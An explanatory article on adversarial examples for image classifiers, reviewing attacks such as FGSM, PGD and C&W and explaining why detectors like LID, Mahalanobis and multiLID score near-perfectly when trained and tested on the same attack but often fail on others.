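# Why detectors of adversarial examples score near-perfectly in one test and fail in others

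## Adversarial examples, attacks and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change is often too small to see. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a grid of pixel values and return a label such as "truck" or "ostrich". Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in such networks in 2013. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an attack of the same name, includes three altered versions of one ostrich photograph that a well-known network labelled a safe, a shoe shop and a vacuum.

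Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label such inputs correctly anyway. This proved hard, and some turned to a task that looked easier, flagging the altered inputs so that a system can reject them (Carlini and Wagner, 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*). A procedure that does this, called a detector, usually computes a score for each input and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Papers that introduce a detector often report that it catches more than 95% of adversarial examples, yet the same detector can do far worse against another attack, on other images, or when somebody else runs it.

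### Measuring the change

Call the original image $x$, the altered one $x'$ and the difference between them $\delta$, with all pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Four measures of the size of $\delta$ are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

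If one pixel of a grey image changes by 0.3, another changes by 0.4 and the rest stay the same, then the L0 distance between the original and changed images is 2, L1 is 0.7, L2 is 0.5 and L-infinity is 0.4. None of these distances perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for the three they use, L0, L2 and L-infinity.

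A perturbation budget, or epsilon, is an upper limit on one of these measures. For small colour photographs, the usual budget is 8/255 in L-infinity. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value change by up to 8.

### Attacks that spend a budget, attacks that minimise the change

A fixed-budget attack takes epsilon as given and does as much damage as it can within that limit. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

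$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which training reduces. It is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The gradient of $J$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. FGSM uses only this direction, not the size of the gradient, and moves every value by the full epsilon in a single step. With an epsilon of 0.25, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits. They attribute this to tiny changes adding up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by epsilon in the right direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the image.

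*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result back into the budget after each one. For a budget of 8 out of 255, the paper's rule gives ten steps of size 1, enough to reach its edge. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that does much the same from random starting points inside the budget. Any of these attacks can fail on a given image, so some of the "adversarial" images they produce still get the right label.

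AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size; Square, a random-search attack that needs no gradients; and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. Including FAB makes AutoAttack a slight mix of attack types. However, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) explains that in the standard mode, each attack receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed. Against an undefended network, most of the output therefore probably comes from whichever PGD version runs first.

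A minimal-perturbation attack turns the problem round: it insists on an error and makes the change as small as it can. The best-known one is the C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in their 2016 paper. In its L2 form it searches for the $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term is the squared L2 distance. In the second, $t$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. This term falls as the logit for $t$ rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once it exceeds that logit by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and a binary search finds a small value that still produces an error.

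The setting $\kappa$ (kappa) is the attack confidence. At zero, the search finds an image that the network only just misclassifies, close to the boundary between two labels. At 20, the wrong label's logit must exceed every other label's by at least 20, which takes a larger change to the image. Higher confidence also makes the image more likely to fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks, each on half of a set of handwritten digits, and tested images made to fool one network on the other. The success rate rose steadily with kappa and came close to 100% at about 20. Transfer between networks matters to an attacker who can't access the target network and has to prepare the attack on a surrogate, a separate network that they control.

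Three more attacks come up often:

- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the boundaries between labels as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.
- EAD adds an L1 penalty, $\beta\|x'-x\|_1$, to the C&W objective, which favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels; with $\beta = 0$ it is the C&W attack again.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, works in L0, altering the most influential pixels a pair at a time until the label changes or it reaches a pixel limit.

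DeepFool is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. The C&W objective above is targeted: the attacker names the label in advance.

The two families of attack make changes of different sizes. A 32×32 colour image holds 3,072 values, and if all of them move by 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.74. On images of that size, the C&W attack with kappa at zero needed an average L2 distance of 0.33 to reach a randomly chosen wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar ratio, with DeepFool's changes about five times smaller than FGSM's, even though they had set epsilon to the lowest value that made FGSM work on 90% of images. A detector that picks up the larger changes may miss the smaller ones.

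### The image collections

Five datasets recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| SVHN | digits from photographs of house numbers | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | photographs of many kinds of object | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 |
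| ImageNet | photographs of many kinds of object | varies; 299×299, colour, for the Inception v3 network | 268,203 | 1,000 |

Attacks with the same name can change images by very different amounts on different datasets. In their L-infinity attacks, Croce and Hein let each pixel value change by up to 8/255 (about 0.03) for most of their CIFAR-10 networks and 4/255 for ImageNet, but 0.3 for MNIST, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so a person can still read them after changes of roughly that size.

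### Kinds of detector

Some detectors use only the pixels. Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones, while MagNet passes each image through a network trained to reconstruct clean images and flags the image if the reconstruction is poor. Other detectors use hidden activations, the numbers the classifier computes in its intermediate layers. One uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic based on how far an input's activations lie from those of its neighbours. Still others use the classifier's outputs, its logits or probabilities. Feature squeezing reduces an image's colour depth or blurs it, runs the classifier on the original and the altered version, and flags the image if the two predictions differ too much.

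Detectors also differ in what they learn from, which is the main division in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review with its own experiments. A supervised detector, such as Gong's network or the LID detector, learns from clean images together with images that some attack has altered. An unsupervised detector, such as MagNet or feature squeezing, learns or sets its threshold from clean images alone. Aldahdooh and colleagues regard the need for known attacks as the main limitation of supervised detection, since the next attacker may use an unknown one. An unsupervised detector's published score still depends on which attacks it was tested against.

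### Scoring a detector

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial.

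All three depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector scores five clean images at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five adversarial images at 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90.

| Flag scores above | Adversarial flagged | Clean flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 88% |
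| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% | 75% | 88% |

The last column is the same in every row because AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, is computed over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. Here the adversarial image scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 88%. Guessing gives 50%. Anyone who deploys the detector still has to choose one row of the table, and they can't work out the other values in that row from the AUC alone.

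Some authors report how often an attack gets past both the classifier and the detector. Lorenz and colleagues calculate this by multiplying the attack's success rate against the classifier alone by the detector's false negative rate, the share of adversarial examples it misses. If an attack fools the classifier on 90% of images and the detector misses 10% of those, the attack succeeds on 9% of images.

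### What the attacker knows

In their 2017 paper Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three attackers, following an earlier scheme by Battista Biggio and colleagues.

The unaware attacker, also called "zero-knowledge", attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is in place. A detector should at least withstand this attack, and one that fails here will also fail the harder tests.

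A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and parameters, and can therefore mount an adaptive attack, one that fools both the classifier and the detector. The difficult part is writing a loss function that covers both and that gradient descent can still minimize.

A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. The attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, runs the adaptive attack against it, and relies on the resulting adversarial examples to fool the real detector too.

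In the usual test, the attacker is unaware of the detector but has all of the classifier's parameters. Many papers call this a "white-box" attack, but the term can also mean that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Lorenz and colleagues use it to describe a detector that reads hidden layers.

### Method transfer and detector transfer

The natural first test for any detector is a matched test, where the training and test data share the same attack, dataset and network. A later claim that the detector "generalises" may be based on either of two quite different experiments.

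In method transfer, the researchers take the same recipe, train it afresh for the new attack, dataset or network, and test it there. When Lorenz and colleagues evaluate one method, a classifier that works on an image's Fourier spectrum, separately on each of six attacks, they are testing the method. A good result means that each attack leaves a trace which the recipe can learn, given examples. In detector transfer, the researchers train once and then apply the finished detector, unchanged, to the new case. That is closer to the position of someone who has deployed a detector and meets an attack nobody foresaw. (Both are separate from the transfer of adversarial examples from one network to another.)

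Carlini and Wagner report one case of each kind of transfer for the same two detectors, Gong's network and a similar scheme by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues. Both caught about 98% of C&W examples in a matched test on MNIST. Detector transfer worked, since detectors trained on untargeted attacks could also detect targeted ones without retraining. Method transfer to CIFAR-10 failed, because even with retraining the recipe needed a 40% false positive rate to reach a 70% detection rate, although its designers had never claimed that it would work on that dataset.

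The distinction hardly matters when an unsupervised detector faces a new attack, because there are no attacked examples to retrain it on. It does matter if the researchers adjust the threshold or other settings to suit the attack. It also matters with a new dataset or network, because even a detector that learns only from clean images has to learn from images that suit that dataset or network.

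## Experiments that train and test on the same attack and dataset

Many of the highest published detection scores come from detectors trained and tested on the same attack and dataset. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Ma, Li and colleagues reported AUCs between 97.6% and 99.2% against the C&W attack on three datasets. Later researchers copied much of their procedure.

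### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In $m$ dimensions volume grows as $r^m$, so anyone who knows two radii and two volumes can work out the dimension:

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

The same method works on data if we replace volume with $F(r)$, the share of data points within distance $r$ of an input $x$. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of $x$ is the limit of $r F'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. When $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, the LID is $m$.

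A finite dataset has no points at distances close to zero, so Ma and colleagues use an estimator by Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues. It needs only the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If the points fill $m$ dimensions evenly, $-\ln(r_i/r_k)$ averages about $1/m$, so the reciprocal of that average is about $m$. Here is the calculation for two made-up points with four neighbours each.

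| Point | Neighbour distances | $-\ln(r_i/r_4)$ | Average | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| B | 3, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | 0.29, 0.13, 0.05, 0 | 0.12 | 8.5 |

B's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it, which is typical of a space with many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume is near its surface. Four neighbours are too few for a serious estimate, and Ma and colleagues used 20 or 30.

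To explain why an adversarial image would look more like B, Ma and colleagues start from the common assumption that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. An attack can usually change every pixel value separately, so it tends to push the image off that surface, to a place where its neighbours come from several such surfaces. This argument is more a motivation than a proof. Ma and colleagues also give an example in which older measures fail to separate an adversarial point from a normal one. Both points have the same number of neighbours nearby and the same average distance to them, but the LID estimate is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one.

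### Turning the estimate into a detector

The detector is a small classifier trained on LID estimates from every layer of the network under attack. Training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of 100 clean images.
2. Make two copies of each, one altered by the attack and one with random noise of the same overall size.
3. Run all 300 images through the network and record the activations at each layer.
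4. At each layer, find every image's $k$ nearest neighbours among the 100 clean images and compute its LID. The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers, counting the input, so each image becomes a list of 26 numbers.
5. Label the attacked copies as positive and the clean and noisy ones as negative, then fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

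The use of noisy copies follows *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). Networks usually handle random noise well, so a detector should not flag these copies. Including them also prevents a detector from scoring highly by flagging every altered input, since it would wrongly flag the noisy copies too.

Most of LID's signal comes from the last layers of the network. On CIFAR-10, LID computed at a single layer began to separate C&W images from the rest only in the fully connected layers, which come after all the convolutional layers. It separated them best at the final layer, which outputs probabilities.

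The 100 clean images in each batch include the unaltered original of every attacked copy, and the test images go through the same steps. A deployed detector would have to compare a suspicious image with unrelated clean ones. It is unclear how much this difference affects the scores, or in which direction.

### The design of the experiment

Ma and colleagues trained one network on the training images of each dataset (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN) and used the test images for the detection experiment. They discarded the test images that the network misclassified, then used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it. The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 84.56% of the 10,000 test images, which left roughly 6,765 for training the detector and 1,691 for testing it, each with its noisy and attacked copies.

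They ran five attacks: FGSM, two versions of BIM, JSMA and C&W, which they call "Opt". For each attack, they trained and tested a separate detector on that attack alone. They used default attack parameters and left variations, such as in attack confidence, to future work.

The main setting to choose was the number of neighbours, $k$. Ma and colleagues tried a range of values by cross-validation within the training data and kept, for each dataset, the one with the best AUC averaged over all five attacks. This gave 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. They used no test images, so the procedure meets the usual standards of machine learning, but they chose $k$ using examples of every attack in the test.

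Feinman and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, and point out that an attacker has no reason to alter an image that the network already gets wrong. This argument doesn't justify removing misclassified images from the clean set as well, as Ma and colleagues did with about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Those are plausibly the images that a detector would wrongly flag, and a deployed detector would have to deal with them.

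### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Ma and colleagues compared LID with two measures that Feinman and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. Kernel density asks whether an image resembles the training images of the class that the network assigns to it. If the network labels $x$ as class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class, the score is

$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

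where $\phi$ stands for the activations in the last hidden layer. Each training image adds a number close to 1 if it is near $x$ and close to 0 if it is far away. With $\sigma = 1$ and three training images at distances 0.5, 1 and 2, the density is 0.39. Move them to 2, 2.5 and 3 and it falls to 0.007. A picture of a dog that an attack has turned into a "cat" should sit far from the real cats and get a low density.

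The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as near. If it is too small, the density estimate has spikes at the training images and gaps between them. If it is too large, the estimate smooths over real differences in density. Ma and colleagues tuned it for each dataset and chose 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN.

Density is of little help when the attacked image lands very close to the real examples of the wrong class. For such cases Feinman and colleagues added a second measure, based on dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally only during training. They kept it on at test time, ran each image through the network $T = 50$ times and measured how much the output vectors $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$ varied around their average $\bar{y}$:

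$$U(x) = \frac{\|\hat{y}_1\|^2 + \dots + \|\hat{y}_T\|^2}{T} - \|\bar{y}\|^2$$

The dropout detector's score is the variance of each class's probability across runs, added up over the classes. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. If four runs give one class probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, that class contributes 0.395 − 0.3025 = 0.0925. If all four runs give it the same probability, it contributes nothing. The idea is that an image near a boundary between classes will change its label easily when units drop out. This can fail badly for images far past the boundary. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests on an attack missing from the training data, the dropout detector's AUC was 2.65%.

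Feinman and colleagues combined the two measures in a logistic regression, which they trained on examples from all four of their attacks. Over all attacks together they reported AUCs of 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN. Ma and colleagues then trained the same measures one attack at a time, next to LID. Their AUCs against C&W were:

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
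| Kernel density | 95.15% | 91.35% | 87.41% |
| Dropout uncertainty | 71.30% | 91.39% | 87.13% |
| Both together | 95.35% | 93.77% | 90.66% |
| LID | 99.24% | 98.94% | 97.60% |

LID also came out ahead on the other four attacks, though its own matched scores there ranged from 82.38% to 99.83%.

The two papers' scores can't be compared directly, even for attacks with the same name. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 form of C&W, which changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 2.70. The C&W images in Ma and colleagues' experiment differed from their originals by only 0.37. The rows of the table above can be compared with each other because they all use the same images, network and attack.

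### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced neighbours with a simple model of each class. They compute the average activation vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely the activations spread around those averages and in which directions. The score of an image with activations $f(x)$ is

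$$M(x) = \max_c\; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The bracketed differences measure how far the image is from the centre of a class, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales them by the usual spread. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the maximum picks out the closest class. Suppose there are only two activations, which are unrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. Two images that each lie 2 units from the centre, one along the first activation and the other along the second, are equally far away in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. The second is larger because clean images hardly ever stray that far in that direction.

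Lee and colleagues compute such a score at the end of each block of layers and, like Ma and colleagues, use a logistic regression to weight the scores. Before scoring, they shift each image slightly in the direction that raises its score, much like FGSM in reverse, because they found that this can widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. They trained the logistic regression on 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the rest. The matched AUCs, in per cent, cover two networks and three datasets, including CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

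| Network | Dataset | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.94 | 99.78 | 83.41 | 87.31 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 99.86 | 99.17 | 77.57 | 87.05 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 99.85 | 99.28 | 95.10 | 97.03 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.94 | 99.57 | 91.57 | 95.84 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 99.77 | 96.90 | 85.26 | 91.77 |
| ResNet | SVHN | 99.62 | 97.15 | 95.73 | 92.15 |

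In this setting, the detector scores nearly perfectly on the two fixed-budget attacks, FGSM and BIM. It does worse on the minimal-perturbation attacks, DeepFool and C&W, even though it was trained on examples of each. A paper that tested only on FGSM could have reported at least 99.6% in every test.

The Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23 of the 24 combinations. In these runs LID scored 82.23% against C&W on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, well below the 98.94% in its own paper, which used a different network and different attack software.

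### multiLID

The LID formula averages over the neighbours, and an average can hide differences. A point with neighbours at distances 0.5, 3, 4 and 4 has the same LID estimate as point A above, 1.7, although one of its neighbours is much closer than any of A's. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, therefore skip the averaging and keep one number for each neighbour. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023), which applied the method to AI-generated images, writes it as

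$$\mathrm{multiLID}(x)[i] = -\ln\frac{d_i(x)}{d_k(x)}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour. Point A becomes (1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0) and the new point (2.08, 0.29, 0, 0), which a classifier can easily tell apart. With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, an image yields 260 numbers instead of 13. Lorenz and colleagues also replaced logistic regression with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote and can pick up patterns that no weighted sum would capture.

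The experiments covered six attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, DeepFool and C&W) on each of five pairings of network and dataset, including one on ImageNet. In each case, the detector was trained on 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images and tested on a balanced set of 400. AUC and F1 were 100.0% in all thirty cases.

The comparisons with weaker versions of the detector are more informative than the row of 100% scores. Against C&W on ImageNet, ordinary LID had an AUC of 62.0%. Removing the averaging but keeping logistic regression raised the AUC to 99.9%, with an F1 of 99.1%, which left little for the random forest to improve. The averaging had discarded most of the useful information in the neighbour distances.

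A score of 100% on 400 test images is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%. Lorenz and colleagues also note that they evaluated every attack separately and with constant parameters, as earlier authors had done, and write that "we do not claim to have solved the actual problem".

### Matched tests in 2025 and 2026

This design is still standard. *NeuroTrace* (2026) evaluates a detector that works on graphs of a network's internal processing. Its "intra-attack" evaluation uses the usual 80/20 split separately for each attack, with 800 clean and 800 adversarial CIFAR-10 examples for training and 200 of each for testing. *FeatureLens* (2025) has a "closed-set" evaluation on four attacks, with 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 normal images for each. Both papers also include tests across attacks.

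*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) applies the design to a detector that works with CLIP-style models, a newer kind of classifier that turns images and phrases into vectors in the same space. Such a model can classify an image without extra training by checking whether the image's vector is closer to that of "a photo of a ship" or "a photo of a dog".

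The detector compares the image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and so on, separate from those used for classification. It condenses the 70 similarities into 43 numbers. Some measure how strongly the image matches each group of phrases, others whether related phrases have similar similarity values, and others how much the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network then turns the 43 numbers into a score.

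For the matched test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far split each dataset into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They trained a separate detector for each combination of three datasets, three versions of the model and five attacks, 45 detectors in all. The attacks were PGD, C&W, AutoAttack, MI-FGSM (BIM with momentum) and Flow, which warps the image instead of changing pixel values one by one. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC over the five attacks, in per cent. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

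| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.58–99.91 | 97.68–99.83 | 98.53–99.95 |
| STL-10 | 96.98–99.48 | 95.38–99.31 | 98.38–99.76 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.15–99.87 | 91.04–99.17 | 98.97–99.95 |

Of the 45 scores, 41 are above 95%, and the other four are all for the ViT-B/32 model on Tiny-ImageNet. The lowest, 91.04%, is for AutoAttack, but the attack labeled AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet is a simpler 20-step substitute for the standard version.

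Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a much simpler detector, which looks only at the probability that the model gives to its top label. It did worse than the 43-number detector in every case on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, often by a lot, but better in six of fifteen cases on Tiny-ImageNet. With ViT-B/32, it reached 99.50% against C&W, compared with 91.68% for the 43-number detector. A matched AUC of 99% is therefore sometimes a sign that the attacked images were easy to spot, and the only way to find out is to run a simple baseline on the same images.

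### What a matched score can establish

The best argument for this design is that it isolates the feature. When every detector is tested with the same images, network and attack, a difference in score has few possible causes other than the detectors. The multiLID comparison, for example, showed that the weakness of LID lies in a single step of its formula. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the same approach to find which of their 43 numbers mattered. For PGD on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16, the statistics on groups of phrases alone gave an AUC of 94.69%. Adding the responses to small shifts and blurs raised it to 97.78%, and the full set reached 98.70%.

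A high score on held-out images also shows that the attack leaves some regular trace in the detector's input, because the detector cannot have memorised the test images. If a detection method fails even after training on thousands of examples of the attack it will face, there is little point in trying it on attacks it has never seen.

A near-perfect score in a matched test leaves open what the detector has learned to recognize. All the attacked images in such a test come from one program with one set of parameters. The detector may have learned something that adversarial images have in common, such as a position off the surface of natural images. It may equally have learned a pattern specific to that program, such as always making the largest change it is allowed. A flexible classifier with 260 inputs could learn either, and either would produce an AUC near 100%, because the test images share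 the program's pattern too. Testing on more images of the same kind would measure the score more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

A detector's score on "C&W" may not hold for C&W with other parameters. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) varied the attack's confidence and found that LID detectors mostly caught fewer than half of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images, even when training and test examples shared the same attack and confidence. Ma and colleagues had presented their LID detector as a proof of concept. The generalisation table in *FeatureLens* leaves out every cell in which the training and test attacks are the same, to avoid overestimating performance.

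## How a high score can mean little

Training teaches a detector to tell one set of attacked images from one set of clean images. Write $z$ for the features that the detector reads, $p_0(z)$ for how common those features are among the clean training images, and $p_1(z)$ for how common they are among the attacked ones. If the two sets are the same size, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an image with features $z$ is an attacked one:

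$$P(\text{attacked} \mid z) = \frac{p_1(z)}{p_1(z)+p_0(z)}$$

This probability rises with the likelihood ratio, $p_1(z)/p_0(z)$. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks estimate the probability with varying accuracy, so a well-trained detector ranks images roughly by their likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking based on the same features detects more of the attacked images at a given false positive rate than ranking by the exact ratio.

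The lemma covers only the attack that supplied $p_1$. Another attack has its own density $p_2$, so its best ranking uses $p_2/p_0$, but the trained detector still uses $p_1/p_0$. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, 2022) describes most detectors of its time as biased toward the attacks seen in training.

The ratio also reflects any accidental difference between the two training sets. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a known type of Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play. One of the five features that best identified harmless apps was the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned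 to recognise which store an app came from.

### A worked model of detection scores

Suppose that the features of clean images are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the training attack moves their mean by a vector $\mu$ without changing the spread. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

$$\ln\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)} = \mu\cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu\|^2$$

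The detector measures how far an image has moved in the direction of $\mu$ and ignores all movement at right angles to it. Dividing $\mu \cdot z$ by the length of $\mu$ gives a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images. If a second attack moves the features by a vector $\nu$, at an angle $\theta$ to $\mu$, its average score is

$$d = \|\nu\|\cos\theta$$

The AUC is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. The difference between their scores is normal with mean $d$ and variance 2, so the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. At a threshold of 1.645, which 5% of clean images exceed, the detection rate is $\Phi(d-1.645)$.

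The table shows three attacks that all move the features by the same distance, 4 standard deviations.

| Angle to the training attack | Shift in score, $d$ | AUC | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 99.8% | 99% |
| about 87° | 0.2 | 56% | 7% |
| about 104° | −1 | 24% | 0.4% |

The attacks in the lower rows differ from the first attack but are no subtler. A detector trained on the second or third attack would do as well on that attack as the first detector does on the first.

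If attacks moved features in random directions, most of them would resemble the middle row, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In the example above, multiLID computes 260 features, and with that many the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.06. But real attacks all exploit the same network and often follow the same gradients, so their directions aren't random and some transfer between attacks is to be expected. The amount can only be determined by experiment.

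### When attacked images score lower than clean ones

An AUC far below 50% means that the detector's score does separate adversarial images from the others, but ranks them in the wrong order. This happened to the dropout detector, which flags images whose predictions vary a lot when some of the network's units are switched off. Ma and colleagues trained it on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 and then applied it to their other four attacks. The table compares those AUCs with the ones from their matched tests.

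| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on the tested attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70.53% | 70.53% |
| BIM-a | 81.67% | 81.60% |
| BIM-b | 2.65% | 97.32% |
| JSMA | 86.79% | 87.36% |
| C&W | 91.27% | 91.39% |

This detector has a single feature, so logistic regression can only keep the feature's ranking of the images or reverse it. In four rows the choice of training attack therefore makes almost no difference. In the BIM-b row the two AUCs add up to 99.97%. Two opposite rankings of the same images should give 100%, apart from small differences between runs. The feature separates BIM-b images from the others extremely well, but in the opposite direction from FGSM.

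BIM-a stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, while BIM-b takes all of its steps, 50 in this experiment, most of which probably push the image further into the wrong class. Ma and colleagues suggest that such an image ends up so far past the boundary that the network gives nearly the same answer even with half the units in its dropout layers switched off. Clean images haven't been pushed this way, and some are ambiguous. Feinman and colleagues had already measured the effect on CIFAR-10, where only 4.0% of their BIM-b images had a higher uncertainty than the originals, compared with at least 74.7% for every other attack.

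In the worked model, an AUC of 2.65% corresponds to $d = -2.7$. At a threshold set for 5% false positives, the detector would then catch fewer than one attacked image in 100,000. Reversing the score would make the detector work on BIM-b but fail on the other attacks, with an AUC of about 9% on C&W. It would be better to flag images with unusually low uncertainty as well as those with unusually high uncertainty. With 2.5% false positives at each end, the model gives a detection rate of 78% for BIM-b. But someone has to think of this before the attack, and it doesn't help against attacks that leave the score unchanged.

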